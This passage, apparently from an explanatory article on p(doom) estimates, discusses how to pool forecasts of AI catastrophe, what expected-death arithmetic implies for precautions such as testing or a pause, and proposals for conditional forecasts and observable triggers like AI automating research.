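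The two forecasts must also be about the same event. If the reader's 5% is for extinction by 2100, it makes no sense to pool it with Amodei's 25% for things going "really, really badly" at an unknown date. If extinction by 2100 made up only a fifth of that 25%, his figure for the reader's question would also be 5%, and pooling would change nothing.

### Acting on a small probability

People who disagree about the probability may still agree about what to do. Axios notes that inside an AI lab, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but almost nobody would accept such a risk from a plane or a nuclear reactor. A person may reasonably have little confidence in the 10% and still want strong evidence of safety before going ahead.

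Even the superforecasters' estimate could justify expensive precautions. A policy that halved a 0.38% risk of extinction would prevent about 15 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. Halving the experts' 3% would prevent 120 million. People who accept either figure have good reason to support independent testing and prompt reporting of accidents, if these measures reduce the risk.

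The choice of estimate matters more for measures with serious drawbacks. Suppose a long pause in AI development would halve the risk but cause 50 million deaths by delaying medical advances. If only people alive today count, the pause would be worthwhile at a risk of 3% but not at 0.38%. Someone who also values the future generations that extinction would prevent could favour it at either figure. *The Economics of p(doom)* instead examines how high a probability of doom a well-meaning planner would tolerate in return for faster economic growth.

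A 20% forecast also gives officials little information about whether a given action would change that probability, as Sarma and colleagues point out. They recommend forecasts that compare what would happen under different policies. It would be more useful to ask leaders for the risk with and without a particular safeguard than to ask for a single p(doom).

Officials can start preparing before they have those numbers. Sarma and colleagues compare AI with a conflict over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is. For AI, they suggest choosing observable triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI independently completing software projects that last several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research.
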